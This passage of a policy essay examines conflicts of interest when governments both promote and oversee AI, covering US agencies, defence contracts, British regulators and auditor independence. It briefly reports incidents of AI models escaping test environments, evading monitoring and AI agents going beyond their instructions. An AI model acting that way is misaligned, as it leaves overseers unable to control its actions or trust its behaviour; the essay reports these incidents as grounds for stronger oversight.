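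If Clayton is right, not every act of promotion threatens safety, because a country with no advanced AI companies would have little influence over how the technology is built. But his argument is about the race as a whole, and an overseer has to decide about particular models. Even a country that ought to stay ahead might be wise to delay one model for two months while its developers fix a fault. An official whose main job is to win the race will find it hard to order that delay, especially when the race looks close.

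It's unclear whether Clayton could order a delay anyway. Neither the announcement nor the accord gives his group the power to block a release, inspect a company or choose its auditor. Other members and agencies have some powers. For example, Ferguson's commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and the Commerce Department can impose export controls again.

Clayton's career gives some reason for optimism. From 2017 to 2020 he led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, which also has two goals, protecting investors and helping companies raise money. The commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during his tenure, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). So a person with two goals can enforce rules against the industry he is supposed to help. At the commission, however, he had statutes and a large staff of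 lawyers to enforce them.

The president's other advisers include people with more direct interests in AI. Jensen Huang advises him while running Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for frontier AI and signed the accord. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. He now co-chairs the advisory council that Trump has asked to write a separate report on AI's risks. But Sacks has also supported the idea of AI companies slowing down, provided they do it without asking anyone's permission.

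The Justice Department has created a task force with a similar mix of duties. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, but it will also advise on laws that "promote SI innovation without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle a case. This may be meant only to keep two offices from investigating the same company, but it also lets officials who have to consider innovation hear of a case before prosecutors seek charges.

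### How AI differs from pathogen research

NIH can stop a bird flu experiment by refusing to pay for it. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a government that thinks a model is dangerous usually has no grant to withhold. As a customer it can cancel a contract, but the company can keep selling to others. Export controls are more powerful, but Congress wrote them to keep technology out of foreign hands, so they would be an awkward way to stop a model that mainly endangered people in the United States. Lau and colleagues report that when the government used them against Anthropic, members of both parties questioned the legal basis.

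Pathogen reviewers can also review an experiment before it begins, whereas AI testers typically receive a model after the company has trained it and may already be using it internally. In an October letter, senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or otherwise misbehaved. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators wanted CAISSI to have the budget and expertise to keep up. Even an impartial review would come too late to prevent an accident during training if it took place just before release.

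The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated private nuclear power, is a closer precedent for government oversight of AI than NIH is. The US government has taken on a similar dual mandate for AI, but it has no power to license models as the commission licensed reactors. For now, a company can release a model regardless of CAISI's assessment, so any bias among the government's testers matters less than it would in a licensing agency.

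The European Commission is the more worrying case on this argument because it both promotes AI and can order a company to withdraw a model. We would learn a lot from seeing it investigate a company it hoped would build one of its gigafactories.

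## Safety review of AI projects that governments sponsor

Governments also fund some AI systems or build them in their own laboratories. The US Energy Department has the same kind of stake in a model it funds as NIH has in a bird flu experiment it funds, so any safety review of the model by the department is a review by the project's sponsor.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in his November 2025 order launching it. The Energy Department is linking the supercomputers at its 17 national laboratories with federal scientific data. It plans to train scientific models on them and to run AI agents and robotic laboratories. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department funded 297 projects in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission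 Awards* (2026).

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) makes the energy secretary responsible for building, running and securing its AI platform. The secretary must protect classified data, meet cybersecurity standards and vet outside users. These duties should make it harder for a thief or a spy to get at a dangerous model, but they don't require anyone to ask whether the department should build the model. The order names no safety reviewer. It requires a yearly report to the president on matters such as the platform's status, research results and partnerships, but the report doesn't have to cover accidents or projects that the department refused.

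Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, also directs the mission. He told FedScoop that each part of the project has included a "red-team, blue-team element" since the first day, in which one team attacks the system with AI and another defends it (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). This is useful safety work, but as he describes it, the teams look for ways an attacker could break in, which is a different problem from a model that gives an authorised user a dangerous ability. Gil also has to defend the programme in public. In November 2026 he rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

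The Department of Energy has set itself ambitious public targets, such as halving the time it takes to deploy nuclear power. Ten of its first 26 Genesis challenges concern nuclear systems, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*. Jamison (2026) reports in *The Genesis Mission* that the department's nuclear weapons agency will concentrate on classified AI.

Biotechnology is also one of the Genesis Mission's priorities. A platform that combines biological data, powerful models and automated laboratories could speed up drug development, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, warn that AI and automation can also make it easier to enhance a dangerous pathogen. They hope the mission will push the government to update its biosafety rules. They also ask what would happen if a private scientist used a federal model in privately funded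 laboratory work. Funding conditions might not apply to that scientist.

### The rule for agencies' own AI

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to review some of their own AI.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, their access to government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, traffic control and the design or use of hazardous biological agents.

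This definition classifies a model as high-impact based on how an agency uses it, regardless of its capabilities. It covers a simple program that decides who gets housing benefits, but may not cover a far more capable model that only gives scientists ideas.

For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test it before use
- write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible harms
- monitor it for problems
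- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give the people it affects a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback.

The impact assessment needs an independent reviewer, but "independent" means only that the reviewer, who works for the same agency, did not help develop the AI. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, and the memorandum doesn't require that official to follow them. OMB encourages agencies to assign this role to officials who are "accountable for the mission outcome" of the AI. Such an official knows the project well and will bear the consequences if it fails, but also has the most to gain if it goes ahead.

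Each agency's chief AI officer oversees the process. OMB tells these officers both to promote the adoption of AI and to manage its risks, which gives each of them a small dual mandate. The officer may waive any of the safeguards for a particular system without OMB's consent, but must first find in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and renew the waiver each year, and the agency must publish a summary. These rules are still much more open than the P3CO framework was, because outsiders can at least count the waivers and read the reasons.

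### Waivers and reclassified systems

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and found very few waivers (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review of an AI tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The tool searches documents for lessons from past work. It is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the department had classed it as not high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver. It is still a little worrying that the officer dropped the only safeguard that brings in someone from outside the development team.

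An agency can avoid the safeguards more easily by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's safety. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact either (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, so the office seems to reason that the AI supports the decision without being a principal basis for it.

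Classification determines which AI systems get extra scrutiny, as referral did for research under the P3CO framework, and the sponsor again controls the decision. OMB's rule is better in one respect, because an official who takes a system off the presumed list must give the chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary of them.

The rule has had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems and stopped using four others. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review.

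The Department of Homeland Security has since gone further than OMB. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that in September 2026 the department gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses. That list includes arrests based solely on an AI system's output. The chief AI officer must document the reasons for a waiver and can't override the law or government-wide policy. The change still alarmed experts, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

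### What replaced the 2024 national security memorandum

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, such as a military command network. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), known as NSM-25, addressed those systems. An accompanying framework barred agencies from some uses of AI, such as removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

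President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and criticizes its "ideological mandates". EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights.

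The new memorandum does contain safeguards. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", demands testing and forbids unlawful surveillance. It gave OMB and an interagency committee until September 3 to write a governance policy for national security systems. The policy should resemble M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

However, the memorandum requires the heads of the War Department and the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence, to write the standard testing methods for AI that their own agencies will use. It also tells them to adopt the most advanced models quickly. They have a strong reason to want AI that works, but less reason to look hard for harm to people outside the armed forces.

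### Defence contracts and a company's limits on use

In July 2025 the Defense Department, now the War Department, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security. The department is more than an ordinary customer when it pays a company to build something new.

The Defense Department also reviews most of the results itself. Under its directive on autonomous weapons, some of its most senior officials must approve certain weapons before development begins and again before anyone uses them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The June memorandum ordered an update to the directive. Congress created the department's testing office in 1983. The office's director reports to the secretary and sends Congress an annual report. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about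 half.

For a time, one constraint came from a supplier, Anthropic, which refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, after talks failed, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

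NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have shown a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the new policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policy's principles to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

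A supplier's refusal was one of the few checks on military AI that didn't depend on someone inside the War Department. There is a good argument for removing that check, because a commander can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during a battle, and voters can't remove a company's directors as they can a president. The remaining checks outside the department are mostly Congress and the courts. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

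### Public computing in Britain and the EU

The British government spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in 2025. The department responsible for the machine also runs the AI Security Institute. If the institute tested a model that researchers had trained on Isambard-AI, the department would be reviewing work it had sponsored.

The EU and its member countries jointly own several supercomputers that researchers and companies can use to train AI models. The EU also helps pay for OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities and companies that is building open language models. Applicants for the EU's main research grants have to assess the ethical problems in their own proposals. The Commission can send a worrying proposal to outside experts before it funds the work, but it chooses both the experts and the proposals they review.

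The EU's AI Act covers only some government-sponsored AI projects. It doesn't apply to models built solely for scientific research or to systems used exclusively for military purposes. If a publicly funded model goes on the market for general use, it is supervised by the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, so the Commission may be judging a model it helped to pay for.

### A Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI

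Some people want governments to build frontier AI themselves. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at all mental tasks. The recommendation included long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies, but no safety reviewer.

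The original Manhattan Project carried out at least one serious safety review. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others did the calculations and correctly concluded that it couldn't. They had strong personal reasons to be careful, but they were all working on the bomb, and because of the secrecy no physicist outside the project could check their work before the first test in 1945.

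CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to more than 20 countries and publishes its research. Since about 2018, European researchers have used the phrase "CERN for AI" to describe various proposals for a shared public laboratory. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, used it to describe the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Some of the proposals would make safe AI the laboratory's main purpose, but researchers who care about safety can still misjudge their own experiments.

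CERN faced a question like Teller's before it switched on its largest collider in 2008, when critics feared that the machine could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of whom worked there, to assess the danger, and they found none. Scientists from outside CERN then reviewed the report for the council of member countries, and CERN published it so that anyone could check it for mistakes.

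This review was still a sponsor review, but a much better one than Bethe's could have been. A CERN for AI could review its projects the same way if its research were equally open. The research probably wouldn't be, because many supporters want the laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy or security, and publishing a powerful model would give it to competitors and enemies too.

### A national laboratory that wants a dangerous model

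Suppose a national laboratory in the US wants to train a model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape existing vaccines. Health officials could use the model to prepare new vaccines in advance, but someone else could use it to design a virus that does this.

The scientists first need approval from the laboratory's managers and from the Energy Department office that pays for the work. The managers work for a private contractor, as they do at nearly all of the department's laboratories, and the contractor wants to keep its contract. The Genesis order doesn't require anyone outside the department to approve a particular model.

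M-25-21 might not apply, for any of three reasons:

- It exempts basic and applied research, unless the purpose is to develop AI for an agency's own use.
- Its definition of an agency leaves out contractor-run government facilities, including laboratories that do national defence research.
- It exempts national security systems.

The second exemption is less clear than it looks, because the memorandum also covers AI that others develop on an agency's behalf, and the Energy Department lists some laboratory tools in its public inventory.

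If the department wanted its own analysts to use the finished model, the research exemption would no longer apply. The department might then have to treat the model as high-impact, which would require an impact assessment and an internal reviewer. But the memorandum requires these steps before deployment, and by then the laboratory would already have trained a model with the dangerous skill.

The July 2026 pathogen policy probably wouldn't apply to the training either. It carries out a 2025 order that defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research on an infectious agent or toxin, while the laboratory would be working with genetic data on a computer. If the scientists then wanted to build one of the predicted viruses to test the model's prediction, the policy would apply and might ban the experiment. If it didn't, the new government-wide panel would review the project and the Energy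 Department would make the final decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | The laboratory and the Energy Department | Nobody, unless the department asks |
| Class it as high-impact | An Energy Department official | OMB can ask for the reasons |
| Accept the risk of using it | An Energy Department official | A reviewer from the same department |
| Waive a safeguard | The department's chief AI officer | OMB hears about it afterwards |
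| Build a virus it predicts, if the policy allows | The Energy Department | The government-wide pathogen panel, as an adviser |
| Share or publish it | The Energy Department | Other agencies, if the department consults them |

The last decision, whether to publish the model, may be the most important, because nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it. M-25-21 directs agencies to share their custom-built models with one another and, where practicable, to publish them. It exempts models that would create an identifiable risk to public safety, but the agency decides whether the exemption applies. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could measure the model's capabilities only if the laboratory invited it.

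If the department classified the project, there would be even fewer outside checks. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, including 340 at the Energy Department, but that public count leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research. If the model became part of a national security system, the department would no longer have to publish waivers under M-25-21. University virologists without a security clearance couldn't point out a safer method, and journalists would have no records to request.

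Members of the relevant congressional committees, GAO's cleared auditors and the department's inspector general could still look into the project from outside, but they would have to learn of it first, and none of them could stop it on their own authority.

Secrecy would be sensible here because an attacker would want a list of the mutations that defeat a vaccine. That risk is a reason to let very few people read the model's results, but they don't all need to work for the Energy Department.

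## Which separations would address the conflict in AI

Governments face the conflict of interest in at least three situations. A ministry may both promote and test private AI, an agency may fund or build a model, or a defence department may buy a model and want fewer limits on its use. A separation that addresses one situation may not address the others. For example, a law requiring the Energy Department to show its own AI models to outside scientists would not cover private companies' models, and a regulator that licensed private models might have no say over what the armed forces buy.

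The table applies the five earlier questions to each situation. Each arrow points from the usual arrangement to the change that would help most.

| | Ministry that promotes and tests private AI | Agency that funds or builds a model | Defence department that buys a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refers? | The developer, voluntarily → the developer, because a law requires it | The agency → an outside board that sees a list of every project | The department → auditors who choose what to examine |
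| Who decides? | The developer → a regulator that can delay a release | The agency → the agency, after answering the board in public | The department → the department, within limits set by law |
| Who appoints and removes the reviewers? | Ministers → ministers and parliament together | The agency's head → someone outside the agency | The defence secretary → the legislature |
| Who pays them? | The ministry → parliament, through a separate budget | The agency → the legislature | The department → the legislature |
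| Who sees the evidence? | The ministry and the developer → the public too, on a fixed date | The agency → board members with security clearance | Officials with clearance → auditors with clearance |

### A ministry that promotes private AI and tests it

In October 2026 Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to judge the risks of their own models. He pointed to the more than 100 specialists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) as an independent check (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). They are independent of the companies, but they work for a government that promotes AI. A month earlier, he had said that Britain should "seize that opportunity" while also reporting a summer of incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). AISI had reported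 at least one of these incidents, so its own experiments may need an outside check too.

The government could move AISI to a department with less interest in the industry, such as the Home Office, which deals with crime and terrorism. This would help only a little. The science and technology department that housed AISI no longer exists under that name, and since July 2026 Narayan has worked for both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is above both departments and has announced that he will chair a new cabinet committee "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The person in charge would therefore have a dual mandate whichever department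 AISI joined.

Making AISI answer to Parliament, as the National Audit Office already does, would be a bigger change. The office examines government spending. Its head serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only at the request of both Houses, and a committee of MPs reviews the office's budget. With the same protection, AISI's director would not have to worry about being dismissed for embarrassing a company that ministers were courting.

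But a tester outside the government might get access to fewer models. Developers don't have to submit their models, and they may be more willing to please a government that could become a customer than a committee of MPs. In 2024 a Commons committee found that even the government's own institute, AISI, could not get access to some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). AISI also relies on other parts of the state. A minister told the Commons in February 2025 that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Testers outside the government would need new agreements before they could see secret evidence about, say, chemical weapons. A law requiring developers to submit their models should therefore come before a move out of government, or at the same time.

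Congress could put a testing body in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, where the president could not dismiss its head. But Congress could still close the body by cutting its funding, as it did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science for two decades.

### What two parliamentary committees want

On September 14, 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single, independent regulator with statutory powers. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block their release.

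The new regulator proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights would approve high-risk uses in advance, order dangerous systems off the market and punish companies that broke its codes of practice, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which would get its own statutory basis. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports that the committee also proposes banning the development of very powerful AI that might escape human control. These proposals would change who refers a model and who decides about it, both of which British developers now control.

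Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion after looking at safety and economic growth. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The committee would have ministers decide how much risk society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the limits. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause risky training as well as block a release.

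Under this plan, AISI's testers would have less reason to slant their findings, because they would not have to defend a decision to ban or allow a model. Companies might also be franker with testers who can't punish them. The ministers who set the limits also want the industry to grow, but that conflict matters less if they publish the limits in advance and apply them to every developer. It is harder to bend a general rule for one favoured company than to approve its latest model just before release.

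The same committee hopes that Britain's skill at testing AI will become an export industry. If AISI started selling its services to developers, it would have a new conflict of interest.

### Who supports a single regulator and who opposes it

The campaign group Privacy International joined other organisations in urging the prime minister to act on the human rights committee's report, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator.

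Britain's medicines regulator is an agency of the health department and gets much of its income from fees that drug companies pay. Judged by who appoints and pays its reviewers, it would not look very independent. Its strength is that a company generally can't sell a medicine without a licence and can't choose a more lenient British regulator. An AI regulator with those powers could do a lot even if it weren't very independent of ministers.

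Existing regulators told the human rights committee in February 2026 that they would rather have a body to coordinate them than one super-regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They have an interest in keeping their own powers, but they also know their sectors. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) similarly warn in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's commentary, that a central body could lack the knowledge to oversee AI in both hospitals and legal services. This is a good objection to one regulator for every use of AI, but a weaker objection to a regulator for frontier models, since a model that helps criminals break into computers is dangerous whichever industry uses it.

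The regulators' complaint about money is harder to answer. The budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. Its chair told the committee that this was equivalent to a 35% cut. The commission has legal powers and is formally independent, but she said it would like to do much more on AI if it could afford to. A new AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, and it would have to compete for engineers with the companies it regulated.

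The government has become less willing to legislate. In July 2024 it promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models. It later said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* mentions press reports of a plan to move AISI to arm's length from ministers.

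The government replied to the human rights committee after the two-month deadline had passed. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government made no commitment to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a statutory AISI, and said it would keep the current framework under review. It has not ruled these measures out. In a letter to the chair of the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham has since said that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, but he is asking companies to cooperate with AISI, and they can still refuse.

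### An agency that funds or builds a model

Licensing private models would not address cases where an agency wants to build a model itself. In the earlier example of a national laboratory's vaccine-escape model, the Energy Department controls nearly every decision.

An outside panel does not remove the conflict if the department still decides which models are hazardous enough for the panel to review. Suppose the department appoints five eminent professors who have never taken its money, and promises to follow their advice. In a year it builds 60 models and sends the panel three. The professors approve two and reject one, so they appear strict because they rejected a third of what they saw. Nobody outside the department knows about the other 57, which may include the vaccine model.

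This is fairly easy to fix. The department could give the panel a one-page summary of every model before training starts, and the panel could choose to review any that worried it. Reading 60 summaries would take a day or two. Each summary would need to state what data the model will learn from and what it should be able to do, because an official who wanted to hide a project would otherwise describe it as "a tool for biological research".

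A safety board set up by law could review the Energy Department's dangerous AI research better than a panel that the department can dissolve. The obvious precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose advice the energy secretary must answer publicly. An AI board could advise the laboratory to train a narrower model and leave the dangerous details out of the published version. The secretary could still go ahead with the original plan, but would have to publicly put their name to that decision.

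The nuclear board has also had to fight for access to what it oversees. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to the department's sites, staff and documents. The board objected, and the next year Congress passed a law strengthening the board's right of access. An AI board would probably have the same fight, so Congress should guarantee it access to documents, staff and test results in law from the start. Its members would also need security clearances, which can take months to get, and this requirement would exclude some of the best scientists.

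Since the board could only advise, it wouldn't have to delay urgent projects much. Congress could instead give it a veto. A veto would prevent more of the dangerous work, but it would also delay useful models, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the members who used it.

### A defence department that buys a model

An army has good reason to test the AI it buys, because its soldiers may die if the software fails. Moving all of this testing to a civilian body would therefore gain little, and it would lose a lot of knowledge, because the civilians wouldn't know the missions and might not be allowed to see the data.

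The department's own interest is a less reliable safeguard when AI works as intended but harms someone else, such as a citizen under unlawful surveillance or a civilian near a target. The department may then see a limit on the model as an obstacle, as the War Department did with the limits that Anthropic wanted. If the objection is that a supplier shouldn't set such limits, Congress could write them into law instead. Elected politicians would then decide what the military may do with AI, and neither the company nor the defence secretary could change the rules alone.

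Someone must still check that the department obeys. Its inspector general can open cases without a referral and has staff who can read classified files. But the law lets the defence secretary stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told, and the president can dismiss the inspector general. GAO is less exposed to both powers because it works for Congress.

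GAO can examine secret weapons and still report publicly on them. In 2018 it reported that military testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017, and that some programme officials had dismissed the test results as unrealistic. The report did not identify the vulnerable weapons, and GAO could report on military AI in the same way.

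Auditors usually review a system after the department has bought it, which is late for an autonomous weapon. Congress could reduce the delay by requiring the department to notify Congress and GAO before officials waive a safety review. In a real emergency, the department could give notice within days after the waiver.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

Governments can also leave much of the checking of private models to private auditors. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The September White House accord relies on auditors too, but lets each company choose its own.

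The best evidence on such audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Esther Duflo, an economist at MIT, and three colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred factories there from 2009 to 2011. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

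Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for one important air pollutant, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a limit. The factories they visited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer expect a flattering report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change helped most. It suggests that legally requiring AI developers to hire an auditor does little if they can pick a lenient one. A state could charge developers a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign the auditors itself. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests, as the researchers did with chimney smoke.

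AI models are harder to audit than factory emissions. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and few firms have the skill to find out. If only four or five firms can do the work, and all of them also want consulting contracts from the same developers, randomly assigning auditors will help less than it did in Gujarat. A state could ban auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit, but that might leave even fewer firms to choose from.

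### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could notice problems during training, as a company's own safety team can, and might also hear about them from worried staff.

Inspectors who work so close to a company may become reluctant to challenge it. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners in the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks. One person told him that regulatory capture was visible within three weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent this at power plants by limiting how long an inspector can stay at one site.

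AI evaluators would need similar rotation, an employer other than the laboratory, and permission to report their findings to a regulator. Under a voluntary pledge, the company sets all of these terms and could withdraw access after a damaging report. Embedded evaluators could make up for a government tester's late access to models, but no US regulator has clear authority to act on their warnings.

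### A separate agency with a head who can lose the job

A government could follow much of this advice and still leave the reviewer dependent on it. For example, it could create a separate AI testing agency with its own building, budget and staff, but keep the power to dismiss the director over an unwelcome finding.

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth and sharply lowered its figures for the two previous months. Within hours President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the numbers. The Senate had confirmed her for a four-year term the year before.

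Regulators in Britain can come under pressure too. In January 2025 ministers pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, because they wanted the authority to do more for economic growth. They replaced him temporarily with a former head of Amazon's British business. Like the authority, the AI regulator proposed by the human rights committee would be independent and have powers set by statute, so the proposal needs strong rules on who can remove the regulator's leaders and for what reasons.

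Established methods and publication dates announced long in advance may offer another kind of protection. The American bureau had both when its staff published even weaker figures five weeks after McEntarfer's dismissal, so a new boss would have found it hard to bury or soften the result without anyone noticing.

AI testers mostly lack these defences. Their methods change with each model, and they usually have no publication deadline. The public saw a letter in which AISI briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI, but that was because he, as prime minister, asked AISI to publish it. A law could instead require testers to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 30 days of a model's release, with secret details removed. Ministers could still dismiss the director, but people would notice if a summary wasn't published.
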